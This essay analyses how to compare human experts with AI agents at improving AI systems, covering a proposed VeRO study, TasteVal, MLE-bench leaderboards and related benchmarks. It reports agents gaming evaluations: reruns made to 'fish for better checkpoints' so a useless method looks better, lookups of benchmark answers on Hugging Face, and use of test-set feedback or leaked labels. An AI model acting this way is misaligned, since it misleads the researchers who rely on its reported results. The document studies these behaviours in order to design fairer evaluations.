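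How a study treats human failures can also change its conclusion about progress. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to estimate the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual one over the same period. ErnestScribbler's doubling times barely changed, but that analysis corrected the human times and kept METR's definition of a horizon. The essay changes the definition, so that a model no longer has to succeed half the time on tasks where people usually fail. However, its horizon is the point where the model's and people's reliability curves cross, and a small improvement in the model can move that point a long way if the curves are nearly parallel. The 1.9 months is therefore weaker evidence than the 28% to 47%.

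In a harness study, if an expert submits a version that scores lower than the starting agent, the lower score should count. If a version crashes on a question, it should get zero for that question.

Programs get an unfair advantage if researchers discard their bad runs as "technical failures". An outage at the model provider is a good reason to restart an attempt. A program that breaks its own code and can't repair it has failed at the task, and its score should count. Before the first attempt, organisers should list the problems that justify a restart, and they should apply that list to both humans and programs.

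### An illustrative study with VeRO's retail agent

Nobody appears to have measured how well experts improve VeRO's agents under fixed limits, so this design is only an illustration. It uses the retail customer-service agent because VeRO's programs clearly improved it and it has a separate test set. The agent's starting score of 0.38 is also fairly well measured, since Ursekar and colleagues averaged it over 21 runs.

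| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting system | VeRO's retail agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini |
| Search space | All the harness code, but not the model, its settings, the shop's tools or the grader |
| Development questions | 120, which each participant may divide between exploring and checking |
| Test questions | 115, hidden from all participants |
| Evaluation budget | 800 runs of the agent on one question each, with a cap on the tokens it uses |
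| AI assistance | The same coding agent for everyone, with up to $100 of its model calls per attempt |
| Time | 16 working hours for an expert, spread over up to a week; 16 hours elapsed for the program |
| Attempts | One by each of eight experts, and 32 by the program |
| Submission | One version per attempt, chosen by the participant |

The 120 development questions combine VeRO's 100 training and 20 validation questions. Combining them lets an expert who distrusts a 20-question validation set use a larger one. The limit of 800 runs matches eight passes over VeRO's training set.

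The program is the coding agent working alone. The experts use the same agent with the same limits, so the comparison measures what 16 hours of an expert's attention adds. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script had a similar structure, but it compared two assistants with each other, not people with a program.

At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used, the experts' pay comes to

$$8 \times 16 \times \$119 = \$15{,}232$$

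Four hours of paid practice on a different agent would add $3,808, and the coding agent's model calls could cost up to $4,000 across the 40 attempts. Bonuses and the cost of running the retail agent would be extra.

**Final scoring.** After the last attempt ends, the organisers run every submitted version five times on all 115 test questions. They also run the starting agent, so that every lift is a paired comparison. They do all the runs in random order over the same few days, in case the provider changes the model. Running a version five times instead of once reduces the prediction noise in its score from at most 4.6 points to at most 2.1.

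The organisers can also check the scoring procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and includes cases with a known effect. The organisers could similarly enter the starting agent twice under different names, along with a copy that has a planted fault. The procedure would be flawed if the identical agents' scores differed by much more than about 3 points, or if the faulty copy scored as well as the original.

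The organisers publish the analysis plan before anyone starts work. The main result is the average score of all eight experts minus the average of all 32 program attempts, with a 95% confidence interval that accounts for variation between attempts and between questions. Anyone who leaves early gets the score of their latest saved version. The report also lists every individual score, but nobody may replace an average with a maximum after seeing the results.

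Fixing the plan in advance matters because the organisers of a small study have many ways to produce a winner. They could drop an expert who "did not understand the task", count only the better half of the program's attempts, or discard questions with ambiguous answers. Each choice might be defensible, but choosing among them after seeing the scores would again mean picking the best of several noisy results.

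**What the study could detect.** Assume that the experts' final scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the program's do too. The standard error is $10/\sqrt{8} = 3.5$ points for the experts' average and $10/\sqrt{32} = 1.8$ for the program's. The choice of questions adds to this, because experts may do especially well on some kinds of request. If the gap between experts and program has a standard deviation of 20 points from question to question, this contributes $20/\sqrt{115} = 1.9$ points. The standard error of the difference is then

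$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 1.8^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

With samples this small, the true difference has to be about three times the standard error, or about 13 points, for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. If the program averaged 0.55, the study would usually detect a difference if experts averaged 0.68 or more, or 0.42 or less. If experts averaged 0.60, it would detect the difference only about one time in six.

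| Experts | Program attempts | Experts' pay | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | $15,232 | 16 points |
| 8 | 32 | $15,232 | 13 points |
| 16 | 64 | $30,464 | 10 points |
| 32 | 128 | $60,928 | 8 points |

Extra program attempts are cheap and improve precision a little, but the number of experts soon becomes the main limit. Beyond 32 experts, the test set matters more. Even with unlimited attempts on both sides, the questions would still contribute 1.9 points of error, making differences below about 5 points hard to detect. The next step would therefore be to write more test questions.

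The 10-point spread between experts is a guess and could easily be too low. The three VeRO attempts that averaged 0.51 had a standard deviation of at least 18 points. If experts varied that much, the average of eight experts would have a standard error of 6.4 points, which is too large to detect anything but a very large difference. Running the program's attempts first would show how much its scores vary before the organisers hire anyone, although experts' scores may vary more or less.

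A result that is not statistically significant would not show that experts and the program are equally good. To show that, the organisers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as equal. With a margin of 10 points, the usual method requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −10 and +10. In this study the interval would extend about 8 points either side of the measured difference, so the two averages would have to be within about 2 points of each other.

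## A study in which experts and models had the same budget

The retail-agent study has not been run, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a comparison in October 2026 that follows many of the same rules. They hired 24 experts and ran 20 language models on the same AI research problems, with the same hardware, limits and AI programmer. The participants trained models and chose training data but did not edit harnesses, so the results don't transfer directly to a task like VeRO's. Still, this is one of very few studies in which people and programs improved AI systems under a common budget.

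The benchmark, TasteVal, is named after "research taste", which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance, so it measures only the ability to design experiments and interpret the results.

### Eight tasks and one shared programmer

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch, spending about 30 hours on each. They keep the tasks unpublished so that models can't train on them. The tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Every task has a continuous score that can go well above what an expert could reach.

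One task, published as an example but not used in the study, illustrates the format. The participant picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool comes from raw web pages in nine languages and is full of navigation menus, cookie notices and spam. A fixed script then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times, and the participant has to find out whether that helps.

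Participants described each experiment in words and wrote no code themselves. A separate AI agent, the Coder, implemented the experiment, ran it on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) and wrote a report. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell it whether a person or a model had written the description. Participants could watch training curves live, cancel an experiment, or ask another AI agent about the Coder's progress.

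The Coder is a strong model, so it might quietly fix a bad experiment or suggest a better one. To prevent this, one AI monitor rejected descriptions that left research decisions to the Coder, and another rejected reports that contained advice or test scores. Participants saw only validation scores. Each attempt's final score was the hidden test score of the version the participant had marked as official, or of the version with the best validation score if none was marked.

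The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, after writing a short literature review during their paid reading time. This baseline mixes the usual rules on AI assistance, because the experts all had the same AI help with coding but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

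No expert reached the limit of 120 elapsed hours, and only 1.3% of model runs did, so in practice the 40 hours of GPU time were the limit for both sides. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and the median model run lasted 48.

### Performance and compute multipliers

Scores on different tasks have different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn rescale them. On each task, a deliberately weak "naive" submission counts as 0 and the best expert's final result counts as 1. If $y_{t,i}$ is the test score of a model's run $i$ on task $t$, the rescaled score is

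$$s_{t,i} = \frac{y_{t,i} - y_t^{\text{naive}}}{y_t^{\text{expert}} - y_t^{\text{naive}}}$$

The *performance multiplier* averages this over a model's six runs on a task, counting any run below the naive submission as zero. It then takes the geometric mean over the $T$ tasks:

$$\text{performance multiplier} = \sqrt[T]{v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_T}$$

Here $v_t$ is the model's average on task $t$, or 0.01 if the average is lower. The floor stops one complete failure from reducing the product to zero.

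The *compute multiplier* ignores how good the final result is and compares how much GPU time each side needed to reach the same score. Let $s^*$ be the lower of the two final scores, and let $C(s^*)$ be the GPU hours spent reaching it:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

$C(s^*)$ is the time the higher-scoring side took to first reach $s^*$, or the full 40 hours for the lower-scoring side. In the paper's example, the expert finishes at 1.0, while the model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, so the compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2 and the performance multiplier is 1.5. If a model finished at a score the expert first reached after 10 hours, its compute multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. A model's overall compute multiplier is the geometric mean over its runs and then over the tasks.

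Counting all 40 hours for the lower finisher makes the measure sensitive to tiny score differences when two runs are nearly equal. Suppose both sides stop improving after 25 hours with almost the same score. If the model is slightly ahead, its multiplier is 40/25 = 1.6, but if the expert is slightly ahead, it is 25/40 = 0.63. This isn't rare, because many runs stop improving early. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's improved their chosen submission's test score after hour 30. Averaging over many runs partly reduces this sensitivity.

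The performance multiplier has a different weakness, because it depends on how bad the naive submission is. Suppose the naive submission has a prediction error of 4.0, an expert reduces it to 3.0 and a model reduces it to 2.86. The model's multiplier is 1.14/1.00 = 1.14. If the naive submission had an error of 3.2, the same two results would give 0.34/0.20 = 1.7. The compute multiplier would not change, since it depends only on when each side reached a given score.

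### Why weak and very strong models need other references

An expert's record is useful only for measuring models whose ability is roughly similar to the expert's. If an expert's first submission came after two GPU hours, every model that finished below that submission would get a multiplier of 2/40 = 0.05, whether it was slightly worse or useless. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there, so it would get no extra credit for going on to do far better.

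Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as additional references, and compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. The experts have no release date, so the researchers assign them that of Opus 4.8. To convert the results into expert units, they use models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references. For example, if a model scores 0.6 against the experts and 0.3 against Opus 5.0, the Opus 5.0 reference is 0.6/0.3 = 2 times as efficient as the experts. A newer model that scores 1.2 against Opus 5.0 then gets 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 in expert units.

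The conversion assumes that the ratio between the two references is the same at every score level. This ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each one. The published multiplier for the newest models is therefore partly estimated through a comparison with Opus 5.0, rather than measured entirely against human experts. The growth rate doesn't seem to depend much on this method, because measuring every model directly against the experts gave a similar doubling time.

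### The best model and the two trends

The table shows the experts and nine of the models, most of them at their highest reasoning setting.

| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
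| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

A model would get a multiplier of 2.30 if it reached the experts' final score after about 17 of the 40 GPU hours. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely above the experts. The next three models have higher estimates than the experts, but the data don't rule out that they are somewhat worse.

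Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treat as missing data. Scoring everyone on the other seven tasks hardly changes either result (Opus 5.5 gets 2.25). An AI auditor looked for submissions that broke the rules, for example by training on the validation set, and the researchers checked each case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the top four models.

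The compute multiplier has risen about 85-fold since GPT-4, but a single steady trend fits the data poorly. Jaffe and Sherburn find a break around the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). They find no significant break in the performance multiplier, which has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8).

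### How both doubling times can be right

Research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Early experiments produce the big improvements, and later ones use a lot of GPU time for small ones. A model that works much more efficiently than an expert may therefore finish only slightly ahead.

If the final score grows as $C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of GPU time spent at the expert's level of efficiency, then doubling either a model's efficiency or its GPU time multiplies the score by $2^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that is an improvement of 15%. A compute multiplier that doubles every 3.0 months grows about 29-fold in 14.6 months. Since $29^{0.2} \approx 1.96$, the performance multiplier would roughly double over the same period.

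The value of 0.2 comes from the ratio of the two doubling times, so the formula only illustrates the pattern, but the results in the table agree with it fairly well. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier rose 63%, from 0.70 to 1.14. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier tripled. Early models produced such poor results that better experiments still improved them a lot, while for recent models each further gain is harder to achieve.

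A laboratory short of GPUs would care that Opus 5.5 needs less than half the experimental computing time. Someone who only wants the best result after 40 hours would get an improvement 14% larger than the best expert's, though the interval around that figure only just excludes the possibility of no advantage.

### Letting one agent do both jobs

Separating the Researcher from the Coder might hold models back, since a model that can't see the code may miss something important. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, with six runs per task. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with separate roles. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The single agent cost about half as much per run, $101 in API fees compared with $190. It did about three times as many training runs but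 scored its work about half as often.

No experts repeated their attempts without the Coder, so the check can't show whether using it helped or hindered the experts. Writing their own code would have let them inspect every detail, but it would also have taken up many of their working hours.

### Hiding the scoring function

TasteVal normally provides a quick and reliable validation score, which real research often lacks. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that withheld the validation set and the scoring function. Participants knew that their work would be scored, but not how.

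Without the scoring function, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier on these four tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower figures also compare models without the scoring function to experts who had it. The experts would presumably have done worse without it too, which would make 0.54 a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare under equal conditions.

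In almost every run, the models responded by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real scores poorly.

### Who checks for noise

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts were still clearly better than models at checking for noise. Fable 5.1 rarely checked for it. The model also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea midway unless there was a bug. Experts typically changed one thing at a time and proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt, about twice as many as Opus 5.5.

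This carelessness does not seem to have hurt the best models much in TasteVal. Their official submissions had some of the smallest gaps between validation and test scores. One likely reason is that the tasks were designed to have low-noise scoring, so a gain on the validation set is usually real. The experts' caution would help more on a noisier problem.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times TasteVal's budget, to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method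 look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the best experts in TasteVal, with a performance multiplier of 0.92, but it came nowhere near the paper in this study. Part of the difference is in what the tests require. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 official TasteVal submissions from 18 models by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' work combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. People and models were competing at skilled recombination, and TasteVal provides no evidence about which is better at invention.

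The human side of Epoch's comparison is also much less controlled. It uses a paper that had succeeded, and the paper's researchers did not work under the 3,000-hour limit. Another team of experts given the same problem and budget might also have fallen well short of the paper's result.

### Which way the design pushes the result

The study compares the best of about three expert attempts per task with the average of six model runs, which makes the models look worse. The compute multiplier is stricter still. At each score level, it uses the expert who reached that score with the least GPU time, so the reference can be one expert at low scores and another at high scores. Because Opus 5.5 is compared with something better than a typical expert, its lead over a typical expert is probably larger than 2.30.

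Having few tasks makes the result very uncertain, though it does not favour either the experts or the models. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, so replacing one or two tasks could change the average greatly. This is the main reason the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from barely more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure, because a task that inflates one model's figure tends to inflate the others' too.

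The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model runs while holding the experts' reference curves fixed. Because different people worked on different tasks, resampling tasks captures some of the chance variation in who was recruited. It can't correct for a recruitment method that brought in people who were too weak, or unusually strong, on all the tasks.

The two sides differed most in cost. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times the $282 cost of an Opus 5.5 run. Both figures include GPU time at $2.50 an hour, or $100 for a full 40 hours, so the equal GPU budget covered only about 1% of the cost of an expert attempt. For the price of one expert attempt, a team could run Opus 5.5 repeatedly and submit the version with the best validation score, or let it think for longer. A comparison at equal cost would probably favour the model more than TasteVal does.

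Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep generating text between experiments, up to 200,000 tokens, before it could wait idly for a result. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the size of any gain is uncertain. Salaries matter less when experiments are expensive. If each experiment ran on 1,000 GPUs, 40 hours would cost $100,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The difference between a $9,000 expert and a $200 model would then be a small part of the total, and the compute multiplier would be the more useful figure.

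Other parts of the design favour the models. The experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working, and the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of each expert's descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten, so the experts were still learning after the attempt began. Rejections used no GPU time, but they used up working hours and patience. More practice beforehand would have been an easy improvement.

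Researchers now use AI to help with ideas and interpretation, so the ban on such help also lowers the expert score. An expert who could discuss results with Opus 5.5 might beat both the unaided expert and the model alone, but TasteVal did not test that combination.

The tasks probably also favour models, because they need only one GPU, can usually be scored in less than ten minutes, and always have a clear goal. The multiplier fell when the scoring function was hidden, which is weak but direct evidence that models benefit from these conditions.

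TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, and several other studies suggest that models are worse at choosing problems. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote research proposals from the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but were far behind on concrete approaches.

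Both tests use human judgement or behaviour as the standard, so a model with better but unusual ideas would score badly. However, the same pattern appears in political economy. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

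## What public leaderboards and existing human solutions measure

One expert attempt in TasteVal cost about $9,000, so few research groups can afford a study like it. Most use an existing human score, from a public leaderboard or from code that specialists wrote for their own work. These scores are cheap to obtain and often very good. But the people who produced them did not work under a protocol, so it is hard to interpret a result in which a program beats them.

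### How a leaderboard score comes about

Anyone can enter a typical public leaderboard. Entrants choose their own models and hardware, work for as long as they like and can often submit many times. Readers see the best result and learn little about the hours or failed versions behind it.

| | Public leaderboard | Fixed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Anyone, sometimes thousands of teams | A recruited sample with known qualifications |
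| Working time | Usually unknown | Limited and logged |
| Model and hardware | Each entrant's choice | The same for everyone |
| Feedback | Repeated scored submissions | A set number of evaluations, none on the test set |
| Result shown | Usually each entrant's best | Every attempt, including failures |

All of these features tend to raise the top score. The winner of a contest with 5,000 teams is probably very skilled and somewhat lucky, and has often worked much longer than any study could pay for.

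### Kaggle medals as a human reference

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the model that makes the best predictions on a dataset. For each competition, the agent reads the description, trains models on the data and submits a file of predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have ranked high enough on the competition's final leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

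The rank needed for a medal depends on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% in a contest with fewer than 250 teams, but only to the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. Gold goes to the top five of 50 teams, or the top 20 of 5,000. These thresholds are meant to make medals comparable across contests, but small contests can still distort the results. In *MLE-World* (2026), which used 17 of the tasks, one contest with 50 teams produced 17 of the 31 gold medals, and 12 tasks produced none. One method beat another by 9.8 points on gold medals but trailed it by 4.4 points on average leaderboard percentile.

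A medal shows how a competitor ranked among the people who entered, but not how long they worked. Kaggle competitors often have weeks or months, while an agent gets 24 hours in the standard setup. Competitors can often make five scored submissions a day, or 450 over 90 days, while the agent can only check that its file is valid. Competitors can also learn from notebooks shared during a contest. The benchmark's rules forbid agents from looking up solutions, and Chan and colleagues disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to any of a competition's top 50 public notebooks.

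Agents have advantages too. They can use methods that researchers invented after the contest closed, and their language models may have been trained on the winners' explanations. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o and found none. Disguising the competitions, for example, changed its medal rate only from 8.5% to 8.4%. Chan and colleagues do not claim the same for later models, which may have memorized more.

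The test data also differs, because Kaggle often keeps a competition's test answers private. In those cases, Chan and colleagues built new test sets from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. Agents therefore train on less data than the original competitors had, and their scores on the new test set are compared with medal thresholds from the original one. The researchers checked that sample and gold-level submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

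Those checks missed some problems. The benchmark's code page, *mle bench*, lists known issues with 11 of the 75 competitions. In a speech recognition competition, the same speakers can appear in the training and test sets, which probably makes the task easier. Three competitions have almost no gap between the median and top scores, so a tiny improvement can win a medal. In four others, the data given to the agent leaks information about the answers. The maintainers have postponed the fixes to a second version so that existing entries remain valid. New entrants must still include the flawed competitions.

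### The state of MLE-bench in 2026

The best agent in the original paper won medals in 16.9% of its attempts. By April 2026, Disarray, an agent that combines four models from three companies, led the public board with 77.8%. Its entry is marked as using leaked test labels. The best entries without that mark scored 61.3%. The four leaks on the maintainers' list could account for at most 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points, of this 16.5-point gap. But Disarray's source code isn't public, so outsiders can't rerun it with the leaks removed.

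*Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reports 70.7% with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48, from one run at each budget. It describes 70.7% as equal to the strongest earlier result, which means it doesn't count Disarray. The 48-hour run won 57 medals. By October 2024, only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The agent's total is impressive, but it doesn't show that the agent is the equal of those nine people, who competed against live opponents and without today's methods.

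Similar results can also come from different ways of counting. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 tasks, or 72%. The paper calls this figure descriptive and separately reports the average medal rate per run, which is the figure to compare with other agents. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals on 77.3% of the 22 easiest competitions with a 12-hour limit, and lists this beside leaderboard entries that had 24 hours. However, the agent collected its medals over a multi-phase campaign, and its method carries skills from one task to another, so the 12-hour figure probably excludes some of the work behind the score.

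Other researchers avoid the public board. *Praxist* (2026) compares agents that all ran on the same hardware, and explicitly excludes the public entries from the comparison because they followed different rules. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) gives each agent one A10 GPU and six hours per competition, and hides the test scores. These comparisons are fairer but can be expensive. The Claude Opus 4.8 baseline in *Praxist* cost $38,370, or about $510 per competition, roughly the price of four hours of an expert's time at TasteVal's rate.

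### Different resources on the same board

The agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard had very different resources. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about an agent of the same name, lists these resources. The table shows some of the agents from that list, along with MARS and a larger version, MARS+.

| Agent | Language model | GPUs | Time limit | Outside knowledge | Any medal |
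|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | One V100 | 12 hours | None | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One A800 | 24 hours | Expert knowledge base | 43.6% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | One H100 | 24 hours, $200 or first medal | Several sources | 50.7% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | One A100 | 24 hours | None | 56.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Two RTX 4090s | 24 hours | 407 Kaggle competitions | 56.4% |
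| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | Two H100s | 24 hours | None | 62.7% |

The 0.4-point gap between MARS and ML-Master 2.0 is almost no evidence of which design is better, because ML-Master 2.0 had practised on hundreds of Kaggle competitions and MARS used a different model and GPU. MARS has no knowledge base, but it does search the web for suitable model designs, so "None" is slightly generous to it.

A more serious problem is that Leeroo stops when the benchmark's own grader reports a medal, so it gets information from the test set during the attempt. Its rates of valid submissions, above-median results and medals are all 50.7%, so every valid submission won a medal. A protocol with a hidden test set would rule out this stopping rule.

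Chen and colleagues also made a better comparison by rerunning AIDE, an older agent, with Gemini 3 Pro on the same hardware as MARS. AIDE scored 32.4%, about 24 points below MARS. Its score on the public leaderboard is 17.1% with o1-preview, which makes MARS appear to lead by 39 points. The 15-point difference between the two leads came from the newer model and the change in conditions.

The agents in the rerun did not spend the same amount on model calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a full 24-hour run cost $60.50 for MARS and $39.00 for AIRA-dojo, another agent in the rerun. A four-hour version of MARS is better evidence for its design. It cost $9.60 and won medals in 28.4% of attempts, compared with 24.4% for AIRA-dojo, which ran six times as long and cost about four times as much.

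Extra hardware helps only if the agent uses it. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs. Its medal rates were 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% respectively, and these differences are well within the noise. In the logs they read, they found no sign that GPT-4o had tried to use the second GPU.

### Why a ranking can't separate better search from more search

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, argues that a high score can have several causes that a leaderboard doesn't distinguish. A research agent produces candidate solutions, and an evaluator scores them. The agent may have found a better way to produce candidates, or it may only have produced more of them. Akhbari writes, "A gain that looks architectural can instead come from more search". The agent may also have found a weakness in the evaluator.

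Given six attempts at each MLE-bench competition, GPT-4o won at least one medal in 17.0% of them, while o1-preview won medals in 16.9% with one attempt each. A ranking that showed only these two percentages would make the models look equally good, but o1-preview's figure rose to 34.1% when it had eight attempts. The multi-attempt figures assume that someone can pick out the winning attempt, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

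More time has a similar effect. PiEvolve appears on the public board twice with the same models, scoring 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24. MLEvolve also scored 61.3% but needed only 12 hours, which suggests that it gets more from each hour, at least on that hardware. The ranking alone doesn't show this difference.

Akhbari's argument is convincing for a bare ranking but weaker when the board also publishes what each entrant spent, because readers can then compare entrants with similar budgets. Human scores have the same problem. A Kaggle team that wins after 400 submissions may be no more skilled than one that finishes slightly lower after 20, but their medals don't reflect the number of submissions.

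### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard controls cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks instead of accepting scores from entrants. All runs used shared evaluation software that records every model call and its cost. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for four or more of the models with the same harness.

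The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and highlights the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent matches. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data analysis tasks, GPT-5 and o4-mini tied at 30% accuracy, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. In most of the comparisons, a higher reasoning setting, which costs more, lowered accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the logs for problems that scores may not show. They found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. They also found a data leak in one harness for an airline customer-service benchmark and dropped that harness from their analysis, although they had already paid for its runs.

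This fixes many of the problems with comparing finished agents. But the costs cover only running the agents, so the results don't show how well people or programs improve them. Most of the harnesses came from earlier work, and the results leave out the hours their makers spent and the versions they discarded. A company could use the results to choose an agent, but not to decide whether an engineer or a program should build the next one.

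### Existing expert code as a baseline

Some researchers compare code written by AI agents with code that experts already use. Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) did this for three image analysis tools in *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*. The agents wrote the code that prepares each image and cleans up the model's output, but they couldn't change the underlying models. The researchers compared the agents' code with the equivalent code from the tools' developers.

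| Tool | Task | Experts' code | Basic agent | Best agent variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Finding fluorescent spots | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Cellpose | Outlining cells | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.417 |
| MedSAM | Outlining regions in skin images | 0.820 | 0.971 | 1.037 |

The MedSAM score is the sum of two measures, so it can exceed 1. The Polaris score is F1, which combines the share of real spots that the tool finds with the share of its detections that are real.

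On Polaris, the basic agent's 0.867 is the better score to compare with the experts' 0.841. The variant that scored 0.929 had some of the experts' code in its prompt, so its result shows that an agent can build on expert work.

Even 0.867 is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues used test scores to choose which result to report. They ran each agent 20 times, with 60 trials per run, then took the 15 candidates with the best validation scores and reported the highest *test* score among them. They meant this to reduce overfitting to the validation set, but it gave the agents several chances at a high test score, while the experts' code had only one.

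The supplement to *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* reports that, among 200 leading candidates for each tool, 95.5% beat the experts' code on MedSAM's test images and 80.5% did so on Cellpose's, but only 10.5% did on Polaris's. The agent's advantage on Cellpose seems real but tiny. It beat the experts' code on all four random splits of the data, with an average score of 0.411 against 0.408.

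The MedSAM result is the strongest, but the experts had a harder job. They wrote code for several kinds of medical image, including CT and MR scans, while the agent could specialise in skin images. Their code might have scored higher if they had written it for this dataset alone.

The paper says the experts spent "weeks to months" on their code, but nobody logged their hours. The researchers estimated the effort from the dates of saved changes and the complexity of the code. The Polaris developers made 12 changes to their image preparation code between May and September 2021, which could mean months of steady work or a dozen afternoons. Cellpose's developers worked on their equivalent code over three years while also building the model. MedSAM's code had no saved history, so the researchers based their estimate on its 255 lines.

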